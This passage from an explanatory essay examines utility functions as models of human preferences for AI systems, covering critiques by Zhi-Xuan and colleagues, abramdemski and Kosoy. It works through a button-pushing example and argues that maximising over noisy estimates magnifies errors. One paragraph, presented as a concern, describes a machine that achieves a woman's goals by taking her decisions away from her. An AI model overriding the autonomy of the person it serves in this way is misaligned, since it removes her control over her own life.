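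One objection is that some values have no common scale. A machine that gave each of Maya's job offers a number would settle how they compare when she hadn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using several utility functions, as we did for Maya, or ranges of numbers.

They also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons. Suppose Maya prefers the law job because it would pay off her debts, and then she inherits some money. A friend who knew her reason would ask whether she still wanted the job, but a machine that had stored only the job's utility would have no way to tell that the inheritance might change her preference.

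Finally, they deny that rationality requires people or machines to maximise expected utility. They point out that the theory places no limits on which preferences are acceptable, so a bully with consistent preferences counts as rational.

Armstrong and Mindermann add a reason for concern even when the machine has learned the right goals. If a woman doesn't always act in her own best interests, a machine built only to achieve her goals will achieve them better by taking the decisions away from her. Their model has no term for her interest in running her own life. We could add one, but we would first have to notice that it was missing, and the same is true of anything else we had left out.

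Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate the standards. A good assistant wouldn't take over someone's life just because this would raise her utility. But the standards don't supply all the information an assistant needs. A good travel agent, for example, has to know how much a client would pay to avoid a stopover, and a utility function is a convenient way to record that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept this, since they object to learning reward functions except in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against one another.

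### Utility of worlds or of events

A machine built to maximise a utility function needs a specification of what the function assigns numbers to. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (abramdemski, 2020) criticises the view that the function assigns a number to every complete physical state of the universe, and that a computer must be able to calculate this number to any desired precision. People care about things like beauty, so a utility function over the positions of particles would need to contain a complete method for detecting beauty. People also had preferences long before anyone knew about particles.

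Requiring that a computer be able to calculate the utility rules out some preferences that seem easy to understand. Suppose your utility is 10 if you ever push a button and −10 if you never do. You can describe any future as a string of digits, with a 1 for each day you push the button and a 0 for every other day. A computer reading the string will find a 1 if there is one, but otherwise it will read zeros forever and never be able to output −10.

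The post recommends a version of Jeffrey's theory, in which an agent evaluates propositions, or events, instead of complete worlds. For any events E and A, her utilities must satisfy

U(E) = [P(E and A) × U(E and A) + P(E and not A) × U(E and not A)] / P(E)

This says that the utility of an event is an average of the utilities of the more specific ways it could happen. The agent never has to work out the utility of an entire world. In the button example, she needs only a probability that she will ever push it. Suppose she starts with a probability of ¼ for the first day, ⅛ for the second, and so on, which leaves ½ for never. Each day she doesn't push the button, she can update:

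| Days without pushing | Probability of ever pushing | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

Pushing the button now is worth 10, so she should do it immediately.

Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing abramdemski's post, agrees that we shouldn't have to define utility over particles, but doesn't think this counts against utility functions. We can define utility over people, or whatever else the agent cares about, and treat physics as a more detailed theory of how those things behave. Kosoy also doubts that we need utilities a computer can't calculate, partly because an agent with them may have no best plan.

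Jeffrey's theory doesn't always help with such utilities either. Suppose we pick a computer program at random, and the button gets pushed if and when the program finishes. We can simulate this one day at a time, but no method can calculate the probability that the button will ever be pushed. Kosoy's objections seem to leave the theory of events reasonable but not necessary, at least for agents whose utility doesn't depend on what happens after infinitely many days.

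### Utility as an approximation

The best defence of utility functions in practice is that their mistakes often do little harm. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option up the list could reverse a model's choice only when the model's own scores for the options were already almost equal. Ford and colleagues cite research showing that people's circular preferences also mostly involve options of nearly equal utility, and that serious violations are rare after allowing for random errors. If someone is nearly indifferent between two flights, it doesn't matter much which one we book for her. A single function that is off by 3% of the fare is good enough for most trips, and it is much easier to check than a list of everything she cares about.

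Kosoy would extend this defence to people whose preferences are only partly coherent and change over time. On this view, a machine would also have to learn how those preferences change, and we needn't expect a mathematical theory of rationality to predict it. Even Armstrong and Mindermann call revealed preference "an often acceptable approximation", though they warn that failing to reach a goal doesn't mean wanting to fail.

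However, this works only if the function is roughly right about what the person wants. The travel agent who turns down Vince's free week makes an expensive mistake, and no amount of data on how the family divides its holidays would reveal it. Maximising also makes errors worse. If we choose from three hotels using estimates that are off by 20% of the price, we will usually get a decent one. But if a program searches 10,000 hotels for the highest estimated value, it will tend to pick one whose value it has badly overestimated. It would be safer for the program to show the customer a few good options and let her choose.
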